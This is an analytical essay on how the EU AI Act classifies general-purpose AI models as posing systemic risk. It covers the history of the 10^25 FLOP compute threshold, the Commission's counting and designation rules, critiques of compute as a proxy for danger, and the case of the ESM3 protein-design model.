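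User numbers, the measure borrowed from platform regulation, suited AI models less well. A platform's user numbers are a fair measure of how far illegal content can spread, and regulators already understood the platform market. Genna points out that they knew far less about the AI market, so it was harder to say when a model was large enough to be systemic. User numbers were also a poor measure of a model's dangers, because one person could cause serious harm by using a capable model to write malicious software. Google had raised a similar objection in October. These problems help to explain why negotiators needed a measure of the model itself.

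### Where the figure of 10^25 came from

The origin of the compute measure is less clear than the origin of the tiers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the suggestion to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but supports this only with a paper on trends in training compute. It also cites a prominent July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, which gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple threshold for dangerous capabilities. Parliament's negotiators had already written "large training runs" into their internal draft in April 2023, without a figure, so the idea reached them before that paper appeared.

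During the trilogue, the negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. The choice determined whether the heavier duties would apply to much of the industry or almost none of it. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) estimated that a threshold of 10^24 would have included GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. At 10^25, Hacker could name only GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini, and thought there might be one or two more. The presidency's figure of 10^26 might have covered no existing model.

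The European Commission later explained that the 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. This is a good reason to prefer it to 10^26, which would have captured no existing model, but it doesn't show that models become dangerous at 10^25. The number may simply be a compromise between the presidency's figure and the lower ones that others wanted.

One of those was 10^24, which the non-profit The Future Society supported with an estimate of compliance costs. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) applied Parliament's Article 28b, the strictest text available, to models trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and estimated that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. If that is roughly right, cost was a weak reason to exempt developers at this scale. The estimate doesn't cover companies training much smaller models, for which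 fixed costs such as documentation would probably take a larger share of the budget.

### First reactions and the votes of 2024

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, published a response two days after the deal. Hacker called the duties for systemic-risk models "fairly comprehensive and good" but the minimum rules for other models "toothless". The minimum rules did not require cybersecurity, red-teaming or safeguards against illegal output, all of which Hacker wanted for every foundation model. Hacker argued for this on grounds of safety and also efficiency, because it is more efficient to fix a fault once in the model than in a thousand products.

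Hacker also asked the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP and even recommended banning the open release of models trained with around 10^23 FLOP. The case for basic security duties is much stronger than the case for that ban, because a company can protect a small model without giving up its business, while the ban would have stopped developers from publishing models well below the level of the leading chatbots.

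Genna reports that the trilogue agreement left several governments dissatisfied, and that France in particular feared it would hinder the development of European models. As few as four member states can block a decision in the Council, so France, Germany and Italy needed only one more. Some countries discussed reopening the trilogue, but the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. Parliament approved it in March, and the member states gave final approval in May.

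France worried more about the future than the present. In December 2023, Mistral was not among the companies that Hacker expected to pass the threshold, and the documentation duties below it were modest. Genna considered those duties reasonable and thought the burden of the heavier ones would depend on how the Commission applied them, for example how much adversarial testing it accepted as enough. But a European company would face the heavier duties if it caught up with the leading American developers, as France hoped Mistral would.

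### Did lobbying dilute the rules?

The rules for most models became weaker between June and December, though the cause is harder to establish. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) compares the texts and finds that Parliament emphasised public disclosure, while the final Act has only one public disclosure requirement specific to general-purpose AI.

In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, Wang (2025) attributes the outcome mainly to European companies. Large American firms had lobbied heavily before June 2023 without changing Parliament's position. Mistral and Aleph Alpha became active in mid-2023, working through their own governments, which considered them more credible than the American firms and closer to European aims. The events of November fit this account well, because France and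 Germany openly cited the interests of domestic companies.

The order of the drafts fits that explanation less well. Parliament gave up uniform duties on 24 October, before both the meeting that broke down and the joint paper. The companies may already have had influence behind the scenes by then, but Parliament also had a good reason of its own to change position, because Article 28b did not distinguish models by size or capability and a tiered system was an obvious remedy.

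The companies' written demands had mixed success. Google asked negotiators to remove the "at scale" tier and compulsory outside testing, and negotiators dropped both. It also opposed a compute threshold and any binding duties outside high-risk uses, but the Act contains both. Aleph Alpha and its co-signatories also failed to prevent the compute threshold, but they won lighter treatment for open models. The deal was weaker on outside testing than their own proposal, the European AI Forum statement, which would have required it for every closed model.

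The joint paper is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the claim that lobbying diluted the rules. France, Germany and Italy published their demand for self-regulation in November, after the negotiators had already dropped uniform duties. They failed to remove the binding rules over the next three weeks, and the compute threshold became ten times stricter between the presidency's draft and the deal. The clearest loss in that final period was the duty to evaluate ordinary models, which the presidency had still proposed on 28 November.

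## Which models count as posing systemic risk?

The December 2023 deal reserved the heavier duties for a small group of models, which Articles 51 and 52 of the Act define. A developer first has to work out whether its model is general-purpose. A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission designates it.

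### What makes a model general-purpose?

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. How the provider sells it makes no difference. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

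A company with a mid-sized model can't easily tell from this wording whether the rules apply to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore contain a numerical test. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate text or speech or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

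The figure is based on recital 98, under which a model with at least a billion parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts), trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. To convert parameters into computation, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in its public consultation, but raised it because the lower figure was based on models from academic groups and research non-profits.

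The test gives only a first indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP passes because it generates text, but it doesn't count as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A weather model trained with the same amount of computation fails because it produces none of the listed outputs. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

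### High-impact capabilities

Under Article 3(64), high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A literal reading might cover only one or two models at a time. The European Commission instead asks whether a model is among the most advanced, and expects the required level to rise as the technology improves. An unchanged model can therefore reach that level at release and fall well short of it two years later.

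Article 51 requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" for measuring capabilities, but the Commission has yet to specify them. In practice, classification rests mostly on the compute presumption. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives the lawmakers' reasoning that, when the Act entered into force, computation was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities." Critics dispute how well this rough approximation tracks danger, but a developer can calculate a model's training compute before the model exists.

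A model can meet the legal definition without reaching the 10^25 FLOP at which the presumption applies. As Article 51 is worded, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the leading models would have high-impact capabilities, and its provider would have to meet the extra duties. But the European Commission says in its FAQ that it does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet those duties unless it has designated their model. This spares small developers from having to compare their models with every competitor's, but it means the Commission must find high-impact models below the threshold itself.

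### Working out the computation

For many large language models, the European Commission accepts a simple estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

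For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens falls below it, at about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and the larger one only about 4 trillion.

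Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they were used, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's worked examples, H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second run at 50% of that speed. At this rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

The Commission asks only that an estimate be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. An error of that size would not change the result for either model above. But a provider that reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold, and its estimate would still be acceptable.

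### What counts as training

The formula covers only the tokens a model processes in training, but Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning after the main training run and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model or algorithm), unless those data are publicly accessible. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. The model with 70 billion parameters would therefore pass the threshold if its provider used about another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP on such work.

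Developers may leave out:

- evaluations and red-teaming, which test the model without improving it;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which help the model only through what people learn from them;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers during training;
- the training of a "parent" model used for distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, usually larger one.

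The exclusion for distillation can leave a very large amount of compute out of a model's total. Suppose the model with 405 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of unpublished training data for a smaller model. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which the developer must add to the smaller model's total. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model doesn't count. A developer could therefore transfer some of the larger model's abilities to a model that stays below the threshold.

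The European Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same main training run as a single model, even if the provider sells them under different names. Further training after release therefore adds to the original model's total training compute. The Commission chose this rule because nobody has yet found a good way to tell a minor update from a new model. The rule also affects deadlines, because models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A version released today may still get the later deadline if it descends from an older training run, and outsiders may be unable to check this without unpublished technical details.

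### When another company modifies a model

The European Commission regards a company that adapts someone else's model as the provider of the modified version only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

For the model with 405 billion parameters, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Since the number of parameters stays the same, to exceed that the company would have to train it on over 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used. A recruitment agency that adapted the model with 100 million tokens from its own files would use less than a hundred-thousandth of the original computation. The agency would not become the model's provider, although it could still be the provider of a high-risk hiring tool.

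Some developers don't publish their training compute. If a company modifying a model cannot know or estimate that figure, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company modifying the large model above would then reach the limit with about a quarter of the computation it could use if it knew the real figure.

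A company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the limit must notify the Commission and takes on the extra duties itself. If the model is ordinary, the company's duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data. Heavy retraining could also turn an ordinary model into a systemic-risk one, because the Commission's counting rules include the computation behind any existing model that a developer builds on. For example, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP to retrain the model with 70 billion parameters would exceed a third of the original computation and bring the total to about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

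The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion. The rule also works better for retraining that uses a lot of computation than for changes that use little but make a model more dangerous. For example, anyone who has downloaded an open model can remove much of its safety training with very little computation. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly altered the systemic risk, but a company that looked only at the threshold would conclude that it had no duties.

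### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP of training computation, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate computing resources well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks begin then, possibly months before the model is finished. If it doesn't, the provider must keep monitoring the computation it uses for as long as the model exists.

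The notification must state the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series produced for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) likewise proposed that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run. They also found that developers needed more clarity about how certain they must be that a model will exceed the threshold. The Commission says that passing it must be "reasonably likely", but whether a model meets that standard is still open to argument when its developer plans to stop just below 10^25 FLOP.

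### Contesting the presumption

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider that disagrees may argue, with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them. The Commission must let the provider comment on a draft before rejecting its arguments, and must give reasons for its decision. The extra duties apply in the meantime.

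A company's most promising argument that its model doesn't pose systemic risk is probably that the model is no longer among the most advanced. The threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP while the leading models have improved, so a company training a model slightly above it today could compare the model's expected benchmark scores with theirs. The European Commission will consider this comparison and how far the model exceeds the threshold.

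A company can't get its model out of the systemic-risk category by pointing to safety measures, such as the model's refusal to help write malware. The Commission reasons that the model still poses the risk and that the provider has to keep managing it. This seems right, because otherwise a provider that did its safety work well would no longer be legally required to continue it.

If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider of that decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

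The procedure is less clear for a model that was among the most advanced when its provider notified the Commission but has since fallen behind. Article 52(5) gives the right to request reassessment only to providers whose models the Commission designated under Annex XIII. The Commission has said that it may consider new information after a notification and set conditions for a future reassessment, so an older model may be able to lose its systemic-risk classification, but only at the Commission's discretion.

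### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, if the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a law firm's reproduction of Annex XIII, lists what the Commission must take into account:

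- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training, or related measures such as cost, time and energy;
- the kinds of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences;
- benchmark results, adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools;
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
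- the number of registered end users.

Annex XIII does not weight these criteria or set a minimum score. Reaching 10,000 business users does not by itself trigger the heavier duties, because the European Commission must still decide whether to designate the model. The Commission has indicated that autonomy and tool use could be decisive for models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running other software.

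The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice. In that case the duties date back to when the model qualified, and the provider risks a fine.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a list, a designation or an accepted rebuttal. It has had little time to enforce the rules, since its powers over model providers began only on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. But companies have had to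 notify the Commission of their systemic-risk models since August 2025. Without a published list, outsiders can only estimate which models are in the group from what developers disclose about their training.

### Moving the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a rule that it adopts itself and that Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for example because better algorithms produce the same capabilities with less computation. The Commission can also add benchmarks, and has said it might introduce further thresholds.

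The European Commission has not changed the figure so far. Its *Article 51* page, which shows the law as amended on 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25, and no delegated act seems to have followed since. Keeping the figure gives companies some help in planning their training runs. But as developers use more computation, a fixed threshold covers more models that are not at the frontier, which would justify raising it. Better algorithms, however, reduce the computation that capable models need, which would justify lowering it. Erben and colleagues recommended regular review periods, with continuing assessment by regulators and experts.

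Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring capabilities more directly. A regulator would choose a varied set of benchmarks, including tests of science questions, mathematics and programming. It would then use a statistical technique called principal components analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models, and compare each model's combined score with that of a reference model. This method would fit the wording of Article 3(64) better than a count of operations does. The regulator would still have to choose the reference model, which is as much a political decision as a technical one, and replace benchmarks once all the leading models scored close to the maximum.

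### What is a systemic risk?

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, for example from a model to the products built on it.

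Some dangers fit this definition well. Suppose only the leading models can reliably find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. The danger then comes from an advanced capability, threatens public security, and could spread through every product that gives users access to the model.

If a hundred recruitment agencies built their tools on a cheap, unremarkable model biased towards men's CVs, the bias would spread from the model to every tool, and the harm to fundamental rights could be widespread. But a much weaker model could have the same bias, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. On a strict reading, it is therefore not systemic, however many applicants it affects.

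Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to this restriction because they see no clear reason why manipulation, discrimination or false information should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. They also point out that "systemic risk" has a different meaning in finance, where it refers to the breakdown of a whole system, as when one bank's failure brings down others. Financial research on the subject focuses on connections between institutions, while the AI Act focuses on the abilities of a single model.

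Hacker and colleagues propose judging AI risks by the scale of the damage, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it is irreversible, and whether it can cascade through connected systems. Under this approach, several ordinary models could pose a systemic risk if they shared training data and failed in the same way at once. They think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, although it lists types of harm, such as risks to elections, instead of giving a general definition.

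The AI Act is inconsistent about whether wide reach is enough for a model to count as posing systemic risk. Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 allows designation for an equivalent "impact". But under Article 3(65), reach matters only for risks that already come from high-impact capabilities. The European Commission relies on that definition when it accepts that a provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model lacks such capabilities. The provider of a popular model without them could use the same reasoning against a designation based on its user numbers. The Commission could reply that Article 51 would have little reason to mention impact separately if high-impact capabilities were always necessary. Only the Court of Justice can decide authoritatively which reading is correct.

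*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) makes a different criticism, that the term "systemic risk" is too vague. It argues that the term reflects lawmakers' uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do rather than a measurable hazard. In finance, past crises show what the term refers to, but the risks of general-purpose models are still largely speculative. The Act therefore largely leaves it to the companies that create these risks to define them. Carey also criticises the sharp division between models with and without systemic risk because it abandons the graduated approach of the use tiers.

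Defenders of the term usually argue that its flexibility suits a hazard that is still unknown. Carey, who supports regulating these models, acknowledges that lawmakers had to act before anyone agreed on how the risks would appear, and compares the problem to early nuclear power. A closed list written in 2023 would probably have missed some dangers that later models created. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. Most providers can still tell whether they have to comply by counting the operations used in training, so the vagueness matters more when they have to decide which risks to assess.

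This defence answers Carey fairly well but not Hacker and colleagues. The words "specific to" exclude a whole class of risks rather than making the definition flexible, and that class includes any risk that becomes serious only because very many people use an ordinary model. The Commission can use delegated acts to change the thresholds, the benchmarks and the criteria in Annex XIII, but not the definitions in Article 3, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to remove the restriction.

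## Does training compute pick out the most dangerous models?

The compute presumption makes sense only if the models above 10^25 FLOP are generally the ones that could do serious damage. The evidence suggests that training compute has been a good guide to which models are at the frontier but a poorer guide to which ones are dangerous, and that this gap is probably growing.

### The case for counting computation

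*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight. Erben and colleagues develop this argument in their study for the Commission's research centre. Lennart Heim co-wrote both, so neither independently supports the other.

Erben and colleagues argue that models generally become more capable with more training compute. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and their errors fall fairly steadily as training compute rises. They cite data on 231 models that show this pattern. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below a threshold will therefore normally get a worse model, which discourages evasion.

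Compute can also be estimated before training, when there is no model to test. Estimates based on hardware and estimates based on parameters differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models. A regulator can compare the two with simple multiplication, and could add a third estimate based on electricity use.

Training compute is harder for the AI Office to verify in practice than in principle. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies have, and cloud companies keep billing and performance records that could confirm a developer's figures. But Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a developer's own numbers with each other cannot expose a fraud if the false numbers are consistent. They also note that the EU's legal authority to demand data from cloud companies is unclear, and that about 75% of data centres are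 outside Europe.

The last argument for a compute threshold is that it spares small developers. Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. That is more than most start-ups or universities could spend on one training run. But this protection shrinks as prices fall. Erben and colleagues also report that computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 each year, which would bring the cost down to about $3.8 million after two years.

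*Training Compute Thresholds* supports compute thresholds but calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk. It recommends using compute as a first filter to decide which models need notification, evaluation and risk assessment. Regulators would then use the results to choose safety measures. The AI Act mostly follows this approach, but it goes somewhat further by imposing cybersecurity and incident-reporting duties on providers of models above the threshold before anyone has assessed the models' risks.

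### Where the link with capability weakens

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so the same ability takes less computation each year. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

An ability that required 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023, when negotiators chose the threshold, would require about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later at the slower rate and about 6.7 × 10^22 at the faster one. The lower figure is below the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The range is too wide to say with confidence how far the threshold would have to fall to keep covering the same abilities.

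Models trained with similar amounts of compute can also differ considerably in ability. Epoch AI tried to infer the training compute of several models from their benchmark scores, and its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two models below the EU's compute threshold scored like models above it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. One of Meta's Llama 3 models used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and scored like a model trained with 2.0 × 10^25.

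Further training can also improve a particular skill with little additional compute. Erben and colleagues describe experiments with GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems on which models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning a model with only 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data raised its score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute.

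This experiment provides little evidence about general ability, since small models still seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones. But some harms need only one skill, such as finding flaws in software. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks, and that it correlates only weakly with performance across many tasks once training goes beyond the main run. The first finding is more troubling for a law concerned with specific dangers.

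Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, further complicates the count. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 model's compute for training after the main run, mostly to improve the model's reasoning. For an earlier model, Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that one common kind of later training took only about 1% as much compute as the main run. They cite R1 and V3, the model it was built on, as recent examples of developers getting more ability from less compute. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes neither.

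AlphaGo Zero, an older Google DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows how much the counting rules can matter. Searching for good moves took about 540 times as much computation as learning from those moves. A developer that trained a language model this way and counted only the learning would leave out almost all of the computation. The Commission's rules avoid this by including the computation used to generate unpublished training data.

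Training compute does not include the computation that a model uses to answer questions after release. Many recent models, known as reasoning models, can work through a problem at length before answering, which improves their results without more training. Epoch AI decided not to estimate the training compute of such models from their benchmark scores, because the usual relationship between the two might not hold. Erben and colleagues suggest, as one way to catch under-reporting, investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Reasoning models weaken this proposal, because their developers could easily come under suspicion even if they reported honestly.

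Small reasoning models are probably the clearest case of a more capable model falling below the threshold while a weaker one reaches it. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, while Inflection-2, a chatbot model from 2023, reached that level. Yet o4-mini is far better at mathematics and programming. Distillation makes such cases more likely, because the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count toward the smaller model's total.

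### How many models are above the threshold?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. The current number must be higher, because developers have released many large models since. The list covers models worldwide, including one from the Saudi oil company Aramco, so it is not a count of models on the EU market.

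Epoch AI gives a compute estimate for 25 of the 33 models. Nine of these estimates are below 2 × 10^25, so an ordinary estimation error could change whether those models exceed the threshold. One of the nine is Mistral Large, at 1.1 × 10^25, which Mistral released in February 2024, the same month that member states' ambassadors approved the Act. If the estimate is right, the company that France had wanted to protect released a model above the threshold within three months of the deal. Only two of the 25 are above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, on a more speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

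Forecasters expect the number of models above the compute thresholds to rise quickly, but they disagree about how fast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI forecast about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2027 range from 10 to 80. Epoch AI counts only notable, publicly known models and excludes later versions built on the same training run.

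The numbers are growing because the compute used to train notable models has increased four- to five-fold a year. At that rate, the leading models would use 64 to 125 times as much compute after three years. A single threshold cannot both stay equally close to the frontier and keep covering the abilities that required 10^25 FLOP in 2023. The Commission would have had to raise it to roughly 10^27 FLOP by now for the first purpose and lower it to 1.7 × 10^24 or less for the second.

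Article 3(64) favours the first aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model that can help someone write malware does not lose that ability when a better model appears. Erben and colleagues answer that society adapts, partly by using AI for defence, so an ability may become less dangerous over time. This is plausible for software, where companies can fix a flaw within days, but less convincing for biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences take much longer to develop and distribute.

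### The case of ESM3

The best-known example of a potentially hazardous model far below the threshold also comes from biology. It is ESM3, a family of protein-design models that the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024. A scientist specifies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The company reports using it to design a working fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58% similar to the closest one known. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and took just over 10^24 FLOP to train, which the company believed was a record for a biology model. Epoch AI found no biology model above 10^25 FLOP.

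Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that ESM3's provider should have the duties of Article 55. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They focus on the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, because anyone can download it. The larger versions are available only through the company's online service, which has safety filters.

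Qureshi and colleagues then compare ESM3 with the legal criteria for general-purpose models. Other software can clearly build on it, and it has more than the billion parameters that recital 98 treats as a sign of generality. But the Act does not specify whether a wide range of tasks within one science is general enough. The Commission's guidelines make it unlikely that ESM3 qualifies, because their criteria include generating language, images or video, and they give models of "physical systems" as an example of models that are too narrow. The researchers therefore conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

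They would prefer the Commission to interpret "generality" more broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines. They point out that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences among the kinds of input and output the Commission should consider. They also suggest amending Article 51 so that a model could be classified as posing systemic risk without being general-purpose, or using other laws, such as export controls on dual-use goods.

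The reference to biological sequences is the best part of their legal argument, since it suggests that lawmakers had such risks in mind. But designation requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 may be excellent at designing proteins, but it cannot write a paragraph or a computer program, so a court could reasonably doubt that it is equivalent to those models.

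The paper also greatly overstates the training compute of the small, downloadable version. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but EvolutionaryScale reports a figure of that size for the version with 98 billion parameters. The small version has 1.4 billion parameters, so with the 771 billion training tokens the paper cites, the usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. EvolutionaryScale trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a fortieth of the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. The small version would therefore still fall below the threshold if the guidelines dropped their language requirement, though dropping it would help cover the largest version.

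The open version is also a weak example of the danger. EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences and listed toxins from its training data. On a test of predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, this reduced the correlation with laboratory measurements from 0.28 to 0.17, about what a simple table of common substitutions achieves. Someone with the right data and some expertise might be able to restore the missing ability.

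Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their risk ratings are subjective and that their chain simplifies practical obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Even a successful designation could not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Their paper shows convincingly that a dangerous biology model could escape the Act, but it does not establish that the open version of ESM3 is such a model.

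### Catching harmless models and missing harmful ones

A compute threshold can catch models that pose little danger, or miss models that pose a lot. To correct these errors, the Act lets providers argue that a model above the threshold should not be classified as posing systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate models below it.

An important advantage of rebuttal is that the provider knows its model well and has a reason to bring the case. But Erben and colleagues observe that before training, the provider has no finished model to use as evidence. Rebuttal also deals with one model at a time, so if a hundred models are only slightly above the threshold and well behind the frontier, the Commission may have to consider a hundred sets of arguments.

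A provider below the threshold has little reason to tell the Commission that its model might be dangerous, and no duty under Article 55 to look for dangerous abilities. Before the Commission can designate such a model, it or its scientific panel has to find the model and gather the evidence. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds, partly because small models increasingly outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold need not be perfect, because the Commission can designate capable models that fall below it. The Commission does have that legal power, but its ability to use it in the hardest cases depends on its staff and information.

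Designation also can't help if a model isn't general-purpose, as the ESM3 case shows. It may also do little about the risks that concern Hacker and colleagues. They warn that a compute threshold can exclude smaller AI systems built deeply into critical infrastructure while covering large models that few people depend on. The use tiers may apply to some of those smaller systems, but the duties for systemic-risk models would not.

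Missing a harmful model is usually worse than classifying a model unnecessarily, because a missed model could contribute to irreversible harm. An unnecessary classification takes company money and staff time, but The Future Society's estimate suggests that the expense is small compared with the investment in a model. This is a reason to accept a threshold that covers too many models, provided the AI Office can still give the most dangerous ones enough attention.

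### Keep the threshold, raise it or replace it?

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower figure covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But if Epoch AI's central forecast is right, about 30 models will be above 10^26 by the start of 2027. The Commission would therefore have to keep raising the threshold, and Erben and colleagues propose two reviews a year.

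Their main argument for a higher threshold is that regulators can examine only so many models. That limit is real, but the Act makes providers evaluate their own models, and the AI Office can choose which ones to examine itself. A long list of systemic-risk models is therefore less of a burden than if officials had to test every one. Raising the threshold would also exempt models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP from the heavier duties just as better training methods are making models of that size more capable.

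The Commission could instead tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. The largest run on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so this rule would have covered six of the 25 models with estimates. It would have included Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, but probably not Anthropic's more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. A moving threshold would also make it harder for developers to plan, and a leading company could influence it by choosing when to disclose a large training run.

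Regulators could use training cost instead of compute, but cost would not measure danger any better. They would also have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and adjust the threshold as chips became cheaper.

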